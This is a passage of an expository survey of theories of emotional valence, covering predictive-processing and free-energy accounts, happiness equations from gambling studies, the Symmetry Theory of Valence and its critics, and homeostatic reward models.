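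Philosophers usually define hope, fear, happiness and unhappiness by desire and certainty. In Joffily and Coricelli's example, Lucia is waiting for a train and wants it to be on time. She feels hope if she is unsure that it will be, and happiness if she is sure. Joffily and Coricelli's own definitions mention neither desire nor certainty, but in their 100 simulations uncertainty was still higher on average after hope and fear than after happiness and unhappiness. In a changeable environment, it averaged 1.07 after hope and fear and 0.69 after happiness and unhappiness. In a stable one, the averages were 0.68 and 0.58.

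This is a modest success, since the simulated agent's emotions are only labels for parts of a curve. The labels fit some real cases badly. People can hope for a letter for months while nothing changes, which should be a neutral state on this account. Also, a smooth curve must stop falling before it can rise, so happiness can turn into fear only by passing through disappointment. Someone who is happily reading when the fire alarm goes off seems unlikely to feel disappointed before feeling afraid.

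### What valence does in the model

For Joffily and Coricelli, valence tells a system how much to trust what it has already learned. If free energy is rising, the world has probably changed, so recent observations are a better guide than old ones. Negative valence therefore raises the learning rate, and positive valence lowers it. The rule is

ln *σ̂* = ln *σ* + *λF*′ − *τ*

where *σ* is the system's uncertainty about an estimate before the adjustment, *σ̂* is its uncertainty afterwards, *λ* is its sensitivity to valence, and *τ* is its mood. The more uncertain the system is, the more its next observation changes the estimate. With *λ* at 0.8 and a neutral mood, a rise of one unit in free energy multiplies the uncertainty by about 2.2, and a fall of one unit multiplies it by about 0.45. A slightly low mood, with *τ* at −0.13, adds about 14% to the uncertainty at every step, whatever happens.

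Joffily and Coricelli tested the rule on a simulated slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. For the first 100 plays, the chance of winning was 50%. Over the next 120, it switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays, and then the first 100 outcomes were repeated in the same order. An agent without valence or mood settled on an estimate of 50% and stopped tracking the changes. With valence, the agent tracked them well and became stable again in the last stage. A more complex agent, which explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, also tracked them but became less stable in the last stage.

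So a signal of this kind would be useful to a learner, but the simulation doesn't treat winning a dollar as better than winning nothing. If the machine stops paying out and the agent learns to predict its losses, free energy falls and valence is positive, just as if it had learned to predict wins, though few gamblers would feel good about losses because they could predict them.

### Faster than expected

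People constantly reduce prediction errors as they walk down a street, mostly without feeling much. Van de Cruys concludes that valence depends on how the rate of reduction compares with an expected rate, an idea he takes from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier. In 1990 they proposed that people feel good when they approach their goals faster than expected and bad when they approach them more slowly. If error is falling by two units a minute and the expected rate is three, valence is +2 on Joffily and Coricelli's definition but negative on Van de Cruys's. He still gives the plain rate some role, suggesting that steady progress may produce a diffuse sense of well-being, while unexpected changes in the rate produce distinct episodes of emotion.

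This version explains why someone making rapid progress can be miserable if they expected even faster progress. It also suggests an account of laughter. A joke builds up prediction error so suddenly that the listener expects to resolve it slowly, and the punchline then resolves it at once.

Van de Cruys explains curiosity in a similar way. If error is bad, it seems that an animal should find a dark room and stay there. He replies that a room without food soon violates the predictions built into the animal's body, and that an animal that expects to keep reducing error will not be satisfied where there is none left to reduce. It should instead look for errors that it can learn to remove, which gives a reason for the mild novelty that Hebb thought people need. Children of 18 months, for example, attend longer to an artificial grammar that they can learn than to one that they cannot. (Researchers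 who train neurons in a dish with unpredictable stimulation rely on the related idea that the cells will change their activity to avoid it.)

Like Hebb, Van de Cruys wants to explain valence without assuming an observer inside the brain. He claims that valence is identical to changes in prediction error, rather than an evaluation added to them.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2020), in *How mood tunes prediction*, apply the idea to mood. They argue that an organism should track expected free energy, a measure of how uncertain the results of its future actions are likely to be and how far they are likely to fall from its preferences. On this view, mood is a forecast of whether things are getting better or worse. They take this from *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), in which mood depends on the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes. An animal that finds berries on several bushes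 in a row has some reason to think spring has arrived and to expect more berries everywhere. When the bushes are bare, a low mood brings its expectations back down. Mood was a fixed setting in Joffily and Coricelli's simulation, but in *How mood tunes prediction* the organism learns it.

### Confidence, preference and the self

Other theorists identify valence with a different quantity. For Hesp and colleagues (2021), valence is a change in a system's confidence in its own model of action, or roughly how far it can rely on its plans to work. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) summarises Hesp and colleagues' simulations of an agent looking for a reward in a T-shaped maze. Positive valence led the agent to take more risks. When the reward moved, valence became negative and the agent explored more cautiously. An improbable sight that has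 no bearing on the agent's plans would feel bad on Joffily and Coricelli's account, but it need not on Hesp and colleagues'.

Pattisapu and colleagues define valence more simply, as the utility of what an agent observes minus the utility it expected. (Their summary of Joffily and Coricelli reverses the effect of valence on the learning rate.) They measure the utility of an observation by the logarithm of how strongly the agent prefers it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose someone looking for a lost wallet thinks there is a 30% chance that it is in the next room. Their preference is 0.9 for seeing it and 0.1 for not seeing it. The expected utility is 0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.7 × ln 0.1, or −1.64. Finding the wallet has a utility of −0.11, so valence is about +1.5. If the wallet is not there, valence is about −0.7.

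Under this definition, finding the wallet is a pleasant surprise, as it should be, because the agent has an explicit preference. Valence defined this way is close to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. Pattisapu and colleagues treat uncertainty separately, as arousal, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself.

In *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) count only prediction errors about oneself. They multiply each error by its relevance to the person's self-image and add some of the valence left over from similar situations. Someone who prides himself on his tact would be more upset to learn that he had offended a friend than that he had misjudged the weather. Their formula depends on the size of the error, not how fast it changes, so valence is no longer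 a rate in their theory.

### Happiness in gambling games

Much of the human evidence comes from games of chance in which players report their mood as they play. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, found that players' recent expectations and reward prediction errors explained how happy they were, while their earnings did not. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* describes the laboratory version, in which volunteers made decisions in a brain scanner while the researchers repeatedly asked how happy they were at that moment. Activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, predicted changes in their answers. The behavioural result held in 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones.

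*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) gives the equation as

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) CR*ⱼ* + *w*₂ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) EV*ⱼ* + *w*₃ Σ *γ*^(*t*−*j*) RPE*ⱼ*

The sums run over all rounds *j* up to the present one, *t*. CR is the certain reward the player gets for declining to gamble. EV is the average return of a gamble the player accepts, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the actual result minus EV. The constant *w*₀ is the player's baseline mood, and the other weights set how much each kind of event affects mood. The forgetting factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1, so recent events count for more. If a player tosses a coin for 10 points or nothing, EV is 5 and a win gives an error of +5. If the player would instead lose 10 points on a losing toss, EV is 0 and the same win gives an error of +10.

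In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, a preregistered replication, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) mostly confirmed the original findings. *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors* (2017) reports that expectations and prediction errors also predict mood changes in people with depression. But in two online experiments with 300 people in total, worse-than-expected results affected how players felt only when they had chosen freely, and better-than-expected results had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for reward size.

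Gambles of this kind do not require learning. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, added learning to test which prediction errors affect happiness. In each round, 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points they would win with each car, which varied at random, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In the stable version, the better car won 80% of the time throughout the 80 rounds. In the volatile version, the cars swapped their chances of winning every 20 rounds. Participants rated their happiness every three or four rounds.

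The experiment separated probability prediction error from reward prediction error. If someone thought a car had a 20% chance of winning and it won, the probability prediction error was 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, whatever the size of the prize. The reward prediction error also depended on the size of the prize, which didn't help people learn which car was better. Happiness followed the probability error more closely. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the probability model scored −698 in the stable game and −559 in the volatile one, while the reward model scored −299 and −319.

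This suggests that happiness depends on learning as well as reward, but not that it depends on prediction error in general. An unexpected win and an equally unexpected loss are errors of the same size, so players would dislike both if any error were bad. In the stable game, however, their happiness averaged 63.8 after a win and 34.5 after a loss. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that an error in a reward task has a sign, so it can be good or bad news. The experiments support a link between happiness and better-than-expected results, but they don't directly support the claim that reducing error of any kind is pleasant.

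They fit a change theory in a broader sense, because a positive reward error is a sudden improvement in how a player is doing, though it is not a fall in prediction error. Joffily and Coricelli proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would fit a predictive model to each person's task, calculate moment-to-moment changes in free energy, and compare them with the person's ratings.

Another result bears on their learning rule. In Blain and Rutledge's volatile game, players' average learning rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47 and their average happiness fell from 55.0 to 49.5, as one would expect if negative valence speeds up learning. However, Blain and Rutledge note that players also made worse choices in that game, which may explain part of the drop in happiness. And although players' choices came to depend on fewer past rounds, their happiness did not, so happiness and learning do not seem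 as closely connected as the rule requires.

Tasks without prizes are a better test of whether prediction error in general matters. Van de Cruys cites an experiment by Schouppe and colleagues (2014) that used conflicting stimuli, such as the word "red" in green ink. People reacted to the conflict as unpleasant, but after answering correctly they showed more positive feeling than after an easy item. The falling-error account predicts this, although people may simply have been pleased to get a hard item right. Van de Cruys also cites Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2011), who found that monkeys would work for a cue about a coming reward even when their choice could not affect the reward. The monkeys evidently wanted the information, but this doesn't establish that getting it felt good.

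Boredom also provides some support. *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements* (2026) cites work by Ueda and colleagues in which emotional responses to a stimulus weakened with repetition, and notes that free energy can account for this. When a stimulus has become predictable, little error remains to be reduced. Hebb's theory explains the same result, so the result does not favor either theory.

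### Pleasant surprises

A surprise visit from an old friend who moved to a distant city years ago is highly improbable, yet delightful. Joffily and Coricelli explain this by arguing that the brain makes predictions at many levels. Seeing the friend is unpleasant at the level where it violates predictions about where the friend is, but pleasant at a more abstract level, where it fulfils an expectation of being close to people one loves. People conflate the two when they describe a pleasant surprise. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that the feeling of surprise comes mainly from lower levels, and felt valence mainly from higher ones.

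Van de Cruys adds that the first reaction to a surprise, in both humans and monkeys, tends to be negative, if only briefly. This is some independent evidence for the reply. The appeal to levels also allows for mixed feelings, because free energy can fall at one level while rising at another.

The theory can explain any feeling if it has enough levels. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge this problem, but say researchers should test the theory together with a specific model of the person's predictions. This is reasonable if the researchers fix the model beforehand, including how much each level contributes. In the example of the friend, Joffily and Coricelli chose the relevant expectation already knowing that the visit was welcome. If an old enemy had turned up, they could have cited an expectation of being left in peace.

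### Misery that goes to plan

Joffily and Coricelli also discuss a pedestrian who sees a reckless cyclist coming and grows more and more certain of being hit. The bicycle moves exactly as predicted, so the theory seems to imply that the pedestrian should feel good. The wet kitchen floor raises the same problem, because free energy falls as the householder comes to think that a pipe may well have burst, and this should be slightly pleasant. Joffily and Coricelli reply that the pedestrian still expects, at another level, to be able to walk down a street without injury, and this expectation is failing. The householder presumably has a similar expectation that the house is sound.

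For pain, Van de Cruys gives this reply a biological basis. A person can know that an injection will hurt, but tissue damage still violates the body's expectation of staying intact. That expectation evolved, and experience cannot remove it. This is plausible, and it explains why predicting pain does not eliminate it.

This theory does not explain why pain stays unpleasant. If a toothache is equally bad all afternoon, the prediction error may be large but is not growing, so the valence is zero by Joffily and Coricelli's definition. A defender could say that the pain throbs, but then each lull should feel as good as each throb feels bad. Hebb's theory has a similar problem.

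Comparing the rate with an expected rate handles this case better. If the body expects to get rid of an error and fails to, a steady toothache counts as slower progress than expected, and so as unpleasant. But Van de Cruys also suggests that people learn what rate to expect, and that this keeps their emotions within a normal range. If so, after months of unrelieved pain, the expected rate of improvement should fall to zero and the pain should become neutral, but for many people with chronic pain it does not. A defender would have to hold that some expected rates are as fixed as the body's expectation of staying intact.

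### Whether the predictions already contain the preferences

These replies all rely on expectations that look a lot like desires. Whyte and colleagues describe how active inference, the branch of predictive processing that deals with action, uses them. A modeller writes an agent's preferred observations into its model, including set points for things such as body temperature. The agent then assumes that it will reach its preferred state and infers which actions would most probably get it there. In this sense, a runner who has overheated still "expects" a normal temperature, even while she reads a much higher one on a thermometer.

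Critics object that this view confuses what is likely with what is wanted. Gershman and Daw, whom Van de Cruys quotes, ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth is so improbable for her. Van de Cruys answers that she has never stopped expecting to be well fed and to provide for her family. He thinks desires are more abstract and less flexible predictions, though he concedes that explaining the distinction will take more work. He also responds to the charge of circularity by arguing that the usual notion of reward is circular, because researchers often define a reward as whatever an animal will work for and then use the reward to explain why the animal works.

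The theory avoids circularity where researchers can identify the expectation without asking what feels good. For example, physiologists can measure the temperature a body defends, then predict that a cool drink will be more pleasant to someone who is overheated than to someone who is cold. In the case of the friend at the door, the only evidence for the expectation seems to be that people enjoy such visits. There the theory takes for granted what a person likes and adds that pleasure comes while the gap is closing. That claim about timing may well be true, but it is close to what Carver and Scheier said about goals without mentioning free energy.

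If preferences have to be part of the predictions, valence depends on more than how well brain activity fits its input. Two people could reduce their errors at the same rate, one by coming to predict a loss and the other by escaping it, and feel differently because they want different things. What the predictions are about is then part of the explanation, which brings the theory closer to rival evaluativist theories. Balduzzi's theory avoids this by tying valence to a rate of change that can be calculated without a predictive model, but it then needs another explanation for the pleasures of learning and of jokes.

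## Valence as symmetry or harmony in a brain state

The Symmetry Theory of Valence ties valence to the structure an experience has at a given moment. A toothache that is equally bad all afternoon is therefore easier for it to explain than for theories that tie valence to change. The theory also makes no reference to what a person wants or predicts. Michael Edward Johnson introduced it in *Principia Qualia* (2016), a short book that inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a group that studies consciousness. QRI's co-founder Andrés Gómez-Emilsson has since proposed ways to measure symmetry in the brain. Johnson left the institute and restated the theory in a shorter paper in 2023.

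### Experiences as mathematical objects

Johnson assumes that every experience has a mathematical object with the same structure. If orange seems to lie between red and yellow, for instance, the object might contain three points, one between the other two. He also assumes that these objects are structured enough to have something like a shape, and that some experiences really feel better than others, by amounts measurable in principle. He proposes that the pleasantness of an experience is the symmetry of its object.

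Nobody can yet construct the mathematical object for a real experience. Johnson took the idea from integrated information theory, in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi tries to derive such an object from the causal relations among a system's parts. Johnson thinks this is the right goal even if Tononi's mathematics is wrong. QRI Wiki's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* makes the identity claim in its strongest form, presenting the theory as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system.

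Johnson's main argument for symmetry is indirect. Valence seems to be simple, indivisible, very important, and a property of the whole experience. If an experience shares its structure with the mathematical object that represents it, valence should correspond to a property of that object with the same features. Symmetry fits, but so might the object's size or number of dimensions. Johnson acknowledges that he cannot deduce the answer this way, so he looks for further hints in pleasures with no obvious evolutionary explanation, such as music. He cites evidence that consonance largely determines which sounds infants of two and four months find pleasant, and observes that two favourite songs played at once sound worse than either alone.

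The musical evidence is about sounds, though, rather than the experiences that the theory describes. Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, says that evolution has wired the nervous system so that rich food sets off a symmetrical state, whatever the structure of the food. This is reasonable, but it means that people's liking for symmetrical faces or buildings is only weak evidence for the theory.

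### Counting symmetries

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. A square has eight: turns of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections in the two diagonals and the two lines joining the midpoints of opposite sides. A rectangle that is not square has only four, the turns of 0 and 180 degrees and the reflections in the two midpoint lines. An object's symmetries together form its symmetry group. QRI Wiki's *PrincipiaQualia* quotes Johnson's 2023 paper, which takes the size of this group as the standard measure of symmetry. On this measure, if experiences were as simple as these shapes, the square would be more pleasant than the rectangle.

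This measure is very sensitive to small changes. Eight identical dots spaced evenly around a circle have 16 symmetries, but if one dot moves outward slightly, only two remain. Johnson recognises that a single misplaced point can break a symmetry, but adds that larger objects may also have more dimensions, which allow many more possible symmetries. He does not know which effect is larger in an object as complex as a human experience. In practice, researchers would have to count near-symmetries. Johnson suggests using compressibility instead, since a symmetrical pattern has a short description. But a pattern with a short description may not be symmetrical. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, which have no obvious symmetry.

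The result also depends on which object represents the experience. Redrawing a rectangle two units wide and one unit high at half the horizontal scale turns it into a square, which has four more symmetries, although the drawing contains the same information. QRI Wiki says the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of object were arbitrary. It suggests choosing the object that requires the least transformation of the physical description, and expects the plausible candidates to have similar amounts of symmetry, though the rectangle gives some reason to doubt this.

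### Pleasant, unpleasant and neutral states

Johnson associates symmetry with pleasure (a major chord), "antisymmetry" with displeasure (nails on a chalkboard), and plain asymmetry with neutral states (white noise). On his account, the least symmetrical experiences are therefore not the worst. Gómez-Emilsson expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular, apart from a few flaws that clash with everything else.

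Bliss and agony are both highly organised, so valence does not simply rise with *O*, the degree of organisation, even though this is a level theory. The theory needs a precise definition of antisymmetry to tell the two apart. Johnson wrote in 2016 that he could formalise pain, but he left this out because he worried that research on it could be dangerous.

Because the symmetry theory is a level theory, it implies that pleasure should last as long as the symmetry does, whereas in Hebb's theory pleasure ends when a pattern is complete. This fits the long, steady bliss that some meditators report, but it makes boredom harder to explain. Gómez-Emilsson answers that the brain adds dissonance once it has stopped learning, and that this is why a beautiful cathedral pleases a visitor only for a while. He could explain a dissonant chord that has become dull in the same way.

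The dark room is a problem for this theory too, since it provides about the simplest input possible and few people find it blissful. Gómez-Emilsson's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (Qualia Computing, 2021) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had asked him about apparent counterexamples. It argues that the theory is about the experience rather than the input, so a restless person's experience in a dark room may be far from symmetrical. But unless somebody measures the restlessness or the added dissonance independently, this reply could explain away any case where a symmetrical stimulus fails to please.

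### Breaking brain activity into harmonics

Gómez-Emilsson turned to connectome harmonics, a method developed by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, to test the theory without the missing mathematical object. The connectome is the brain's wiring, and its harmonics are the patterns of activity that the wiring naturally supports, like the vibration patterns of a drum skin. *N,N-dimethyltryptamine effects on connectome harmonics, subjective experience and comparative psychedelic experiences* (Vohryzek, Luppi and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to a Fourier transform, which splits a sound into pure tones. Coarse harmonics vary slowly across the whole brain, and fine ones differ even between closely connected places.

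Take a toy brain with three regions in a row, where the middle one is connected to both of the others. Researchers find the harmonics from a matrix called the Laplacian, which compares the activity of each region with that of its neighbours:

*L***ψ***ₖ* = *λₖ***ψ***ₖ*

Each **ψ***ₖ* is a harmonic, and a larger *λₖ* means a finer pattern. The toy brain has three harmonics: (1, 1, 1) with *λ* = 0, (1, 0, −1) with *λ* = 1, and (1, −2, 1) with *λ* = 3. Activity of (4, 1, 1) in the three regions is 2 times the first harmonic plus 1.5 times the second plus 0.5 times the third. A real study has thousands of harmonics, and their weights change from moment to moment.

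In *Quantifying Bliss*, Gómez-Emilsson (2017) proposed a way to score how well the active harmonics go together. Activity that the harmonics cannot account for counts as noise. He then calculates the dissonance of each pair of active harmonics, which is high if their frequencies are close but different and also depends on the power of the weaker one. Consonance is the total possible interaction minus the total dissonance. He predicts that consonance will go with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with emotional flatness. Mixed feelings are possible because some frequencies can be consonant while others are dissonant.

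The scoring rule comes from music. Tones of 220 and 440 Hz, an octave apart, are consonant. Scientific American's *Why We Need to Study Consciousness* explains that such a chord is symmetrical in that its waveform stays the same when shifted by a fixed amount of time. Here the shift is 1/220 of a second. Tones of 440 and 466 Hz, about a semitone apart, are dissonant. Together they swell and fade 26 times a second, which makes the sound rough, and their combined waveform repeats only every half second.

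However, a strict rule about repetition would misjudge some pairs of tones. Tones of 440 and 881 Hz are almost an octave apart and sound much smoother than the semitone, but their combined waveform takes a second to repeat. QRI Wiki makes the same point about simple frequency ratios, and this is why Gómez-Emilsson's score depends on how close two frequencies are.

It is doubtful that this rule carries over to the brain. Two tones sound rough when they fall within the same critical band, a range of frequencies the ear cannot fully separate, and the band's width depends largely on the mechanics of the inner ear. Gómez-Emilsson assumes, without showing, that brain harmonics have a similar band. In addition, the frequency of a connectome harmonic measures how fine its pattern is in space, so two patterns of similar fineness will not beat against each other like two tones unless they also oscillate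 at similar rates. He proposes to compare both kinds of frequency, but brain scans are poorly suited to this. Vohryzek and colleagues, for example, kept only fluctuations that take between 12.5 and 100 seconds.

Roughness may not be what makes dissonance unpleasant, even in music. McDermott, Lehr and Oxenham (2010) discuss another explanation, that people like consonant chords because their frequencies resemble those of a single note. They found that listeners who preferred consonant chords also tended to prefer sounds with such frequencies, but did not especially dislike beating. Learning may also matter, and *Musical consonance* (2025), a review of research on humans and other animals, treats the question as open. If roughness is not what makes dissonance unpleasant, Gómez-Emilsson's score measures the wrong feature of harmony.

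### Predictions and tests

Johnson proposed three tests in 2016. In one, experimenters would check whether pleasant brain states are more compressible than unpleasant ones when people are equally conscious. In another, they would stimulate the vagus nerve, which runs between the brain and the body, in time with harmonious music, and compare this with unsynchronised or dissonant stimulation.

The most direct test would use magnetic pulses to stimulate the thalamus, first with a harmonious set of frequencies that starts with 1, 2, 4 and 6 Hz, and then with a dissonant set that starts with 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02 Hz. Johnson predicted that the harmonious set would feel significantly better. This is a bold prediction, because corresponding frequencies in the two sets differ by at most 0.07 Hz. Corresponding waves would take at least 14 seconds to drift a full cycle apart, so one-second bursts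 of the two sets would be almost the same stimulus.

Gómez-Emilsson's predictions about drugs are also specific enough to test:

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High at all frequencies | High at all frequencies | Low |
| MDMA | High at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| SSRI antidepressants | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids, at euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced | Slightly increased |
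| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little changed | Reduced |

Nobody has published a decisive test. Researchers would at least have to score the consonance of people's brain harmonics and compare the scores with how good those people say they feel. In 2020 Gómez-Emilsson hoped that QRI's analysis would be finished soon. In 2021 a neuroscientist suggested scanning people while they are suffering and while they are at peace to see whether the scores differ. Johnson said that the institute had just received promising scans of advanced meditators, but no result has followed. Gómez-Emilsson has also said that a positive result would validate the theory but a negative one would not invalidate it, because symmetry could show up in other ways.

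The existing evidence is indirect. Gómez-Emilsson emphasizes a 2019 study by Paul Dennison, who recorded electrical activity from the scalp during jhana, a series of deep absorption states in Buddhist meditation. The recordings showed a strong rhythm at 5.6 Hz and another at 11.23 Hz, almost exactly an octave higher. Gómez-Emilsson argues that the symmetry theory explains this result, which would otherwise be surprising. But any repeating wave other than a sine wave has components at multiples of its basic frequency. A single rhythm with sharp peaks would produce the same pair, so the result doesn't show two brain patterns in harmony.

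He also cites recordings of people on the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, in which activity became more coherent across the brain. He admits that coherence alone doesn't predict pleasure, since half the brain could be coherent at one frequency and half at a slightly different one. (Many seizures are highly synchronised too.)

*The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (Yang, Potash and colleagues, 2025) provides better data on jhana. The researchers used a very powerful scanner to compare brain activity in 20 advanced meditators during the eight jhana states and during counting and memory tasks. The early states are joyful and blissful, while the later ones feel formless and spacious. The researchers broke brain activity into 200 natural patterns based on the shape of the cortex rather than its wiring. The patterns' overall power was lower in jhana than in the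 control tasks. It fell from the first state to the fifth, then partly recovered, and was not associated with how equanimous or formless the meditators said the states were.

This is compatible with the symmetry theory, because quiet patterns can still be consonant with one another, but it doesn't support the idea that deep meditation feels good because it amplifies the brain's natural harmonics. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier study of a single meditator found the opposite, possibly because of individual differences. Another case study, *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing* (2025), followed one person with over 20,000 hours of practice through 29 sessions. It measured how activity in different brain regions was related, but didn't measure symmetry.

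The closest evidence on drugs comes from Vohryzek and colleagues, who analysed scans of 17 people given the psychedelic DMT and a placebo on separate days. DMT reduced the energy in coarse harmonics, increased it in fine ones, and made the mixture of active harmonics more varied. These changes followed the participants' minute-by-minute ratings of the experience's intensity. The participants did not rate how pleasant it was, and an intense DMT experience can be wonderful or horrible. The pattern resembled the effects of LSD and ketamine and was roughly the reverse of the effect of anaesthesia, which suggests that it reflects a broader change in consciousness than a change in valence. QRI's own recent work on psychedelics has also turned to other questions. Qualia Computing's *QRI Presents* announced a 2026 retreat to test whether non-linear optics helps explain what people see on DMT.

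### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, doubts that the word "symmetry" has a clear meaning here. Reflecting the brain front to back would change it, because the frontal lobes would end up where the visual areas are. The left and right halves are roughly mirror images, but they remain so whatever mood a person is in. He also can't think of a transformation that would leave an experience unchanged. He joked that the experience of someone thinking only about cucumber sandwiches might stay the same if the concepts of rain and snow were swapped. He thinks compressibility doesn't work either, because the experience of a person who can think of nothing but a throbbing toe contains little information but is still unpleasant.

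Johnson replied that the theory is about the mathematical representation of an experience, not the layout of the brain. He expects the right measure of symmetry to be obvious once there is a full theory of consciousness, and he accepted that his formalism depends on such a theory, which does not yet exist. This answers the point about reflecting the brain, but for now the theory can be tested only through proxies such as connectome harmonics. The toe could count as an almost regular state with a clashing flaw, but confirming this would require a definition of antisymmetry.

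Byrnes also objected that waves and symmetries carry little information, but people can tell a sore arm from a sore finger or from guilt. Johnson answered by comparing the brain to a spider's web, in which a trapped fly disturbs the vibrations in a way that reveals its location. A simpler answer, which another commenter suggested and Byrnes agreed with, is that the place and quality of a pain are separate from its valence.

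His strongest objection concerns cause and effect. Pain changes what people do, so some signal about it has to reach the circuits that control behaviour. But a single neuron receives only a few of the brain's signals and cannot easily detect a harmony spread across the whole brain. It is also unclear how one injured finger would reliably disrupt that harmony. Byrnes compared the theory to a claim that analysing the bits in a computer's memory as waves can show how well Super Mario is doing. Even if the correlation held, it would look like a coincidence, because the game does not use the waves to keep score.

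Johnson suggested that the brain may compute with harmonics. Small circuits would move toward local symmetry, larger networks would move toward symmetry on their own scale, and information could pass between the scales. Another defender compared valence to viscosity, which belongs to a liquid as a whole although no single molecule has access to it. The comparison shows how a global property can arise from local events. But viscosity slows a spoon through forces between molecules, and the corresponding forces in the brain would be ordinary signals between neurons. Supporters still have to explain why those signals would make people avoid dissonance.

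Gómez-Emilsson proposes that the brain's pleasure centres, the regions whose activity seems to produce pleasure, work as "tuning knobs" by providing short cuts between distant parts of the brain, so that the whole network can synchronise. His proposal suggests an experiment that could distinguish the symmetry theory from theories based on particular circuits. If the symmetry theory is right, activating the pleasure centres while preventing large-scale harmony should produce no pleasure, and producing harmony while suppressing the pleasure centres should still produce pleasure. Nobody has done this experiment, and it would be difficult, since drugs or currents strong enough to disrupt harmony would probably disrupt much else.

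### Taylor's review

Jessica Taylor, who has written on agency and the philosophy of science, also reviewed *Principia Qualia*. She found it plausible that experiences have a mathematical structure and that valence is a simple, global feature of them, but she thought Johnson moved much too quickly from there to symmetry in physical systems. A theory has to connect physics to experience through chemistry, neurons and psychology. Otherwise, a uniform rock might count as happy because it is highly symmetrical. She therefore thought that experiments looking for correlations would reveal little until there was a broader theory of consciousness.

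Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so a theory that starts from physics may be able to reach high-level experience. He added that his 2023 paper has a clearer explanation of the motivation and better tests. If the theory applies only to conscious systems, the rock is not a counterexample, but the theory doesn't specify which systems are conscious. Taylor's view of experiments seems too pessimistic. If brain consonance predicted how pleasant or painful meals, music and toothaches are, that would be worth knowing even without a theory of consciousness, just as measuring temperature was useful before people understood heat.

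Taylor also objected to maximising symmetry, because she values interesting experiences and these tend to be complex. Johnson has since said that he does not consider maximising pleasure a practical ethics. Taylor's objection is mainly about what is valuable, and pleasure could be symmetry even if a good life needs much more than pleasure.

But she also pointed out a problem that Johnson had noticed. If integrated information measures consciousness, maximising symmetry makes consciousness fall very rapidly. Gómez-Emilsson accepts something similar when he says that the most blissful states contain almost no information. The theory therefore needs to explain how an experience can keep getting simpler without fading away, and why it should become more pleasant as it does.

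## Valence as sensed movement toward or away from a system's own breakdown

The symmetry theory does not mention survival, yet hunger, suffocation and injury all threaten it and all feel bad. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that such threats feel bad because feelings keep an organism informed about how well its body is maintaining itself. Mark Solms, who builds on this idea, summarises it in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019) by saying that pleasant feelings indicate that the chances of survival and reproduction are improving, and unpleasant feelings indicate that they are getting worse.

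In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) connect feelings with homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within limits that support life. Hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being let a creature know whether it is doing well or badly and what it may need to do next. Bacteria and plants also sense and respond, but Damasio and Damasio deny that they feel anything, because they have no nervous system that could represent their own condition.

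It is unclear whether this is a level theory or a change theory. "Improving chances" suggests change, while "faring well" suggests a level. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, write that these feelings arise when the body departs significantly from balance, which also sounds like a level. A patient whose fever is coming down is still ill but getting better, so she should feel bad if the theory is about level and good if it is about change.

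Singer and Damasio also describe how the brain could continuously receive information about the body's condition. Most of the nerve fibres that carry this information have little or no myelin, the insulation that speeds up other nerves, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can influence them along their length. This may explain how the brain keeps track of the body, but not why some of what it registers is unpleasant.

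### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a mathematical version of the idea. They assume that the body has a setpoint, or ideal value, for each quantity it regulates. An animal's "drive" is its overall distance from these setpoints, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

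reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose an animal is *x* units short of energy and *y* units short of water. One measure of drive that fits Keramati and Gutkin's conditions is √(*x*⁴ + *y*⁴). If the animal has enough water and is 6 units short of energy, a meal that provides 2 units of energy reduces drive from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. If it is only 2 units short of energy, the same meal gives a reward of 4. If it is already full, the meal takes it past the setpoint and the reward is −4. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. If the animal is 2 units short of energy and 4 units short of water, the reward is only about 0.5.

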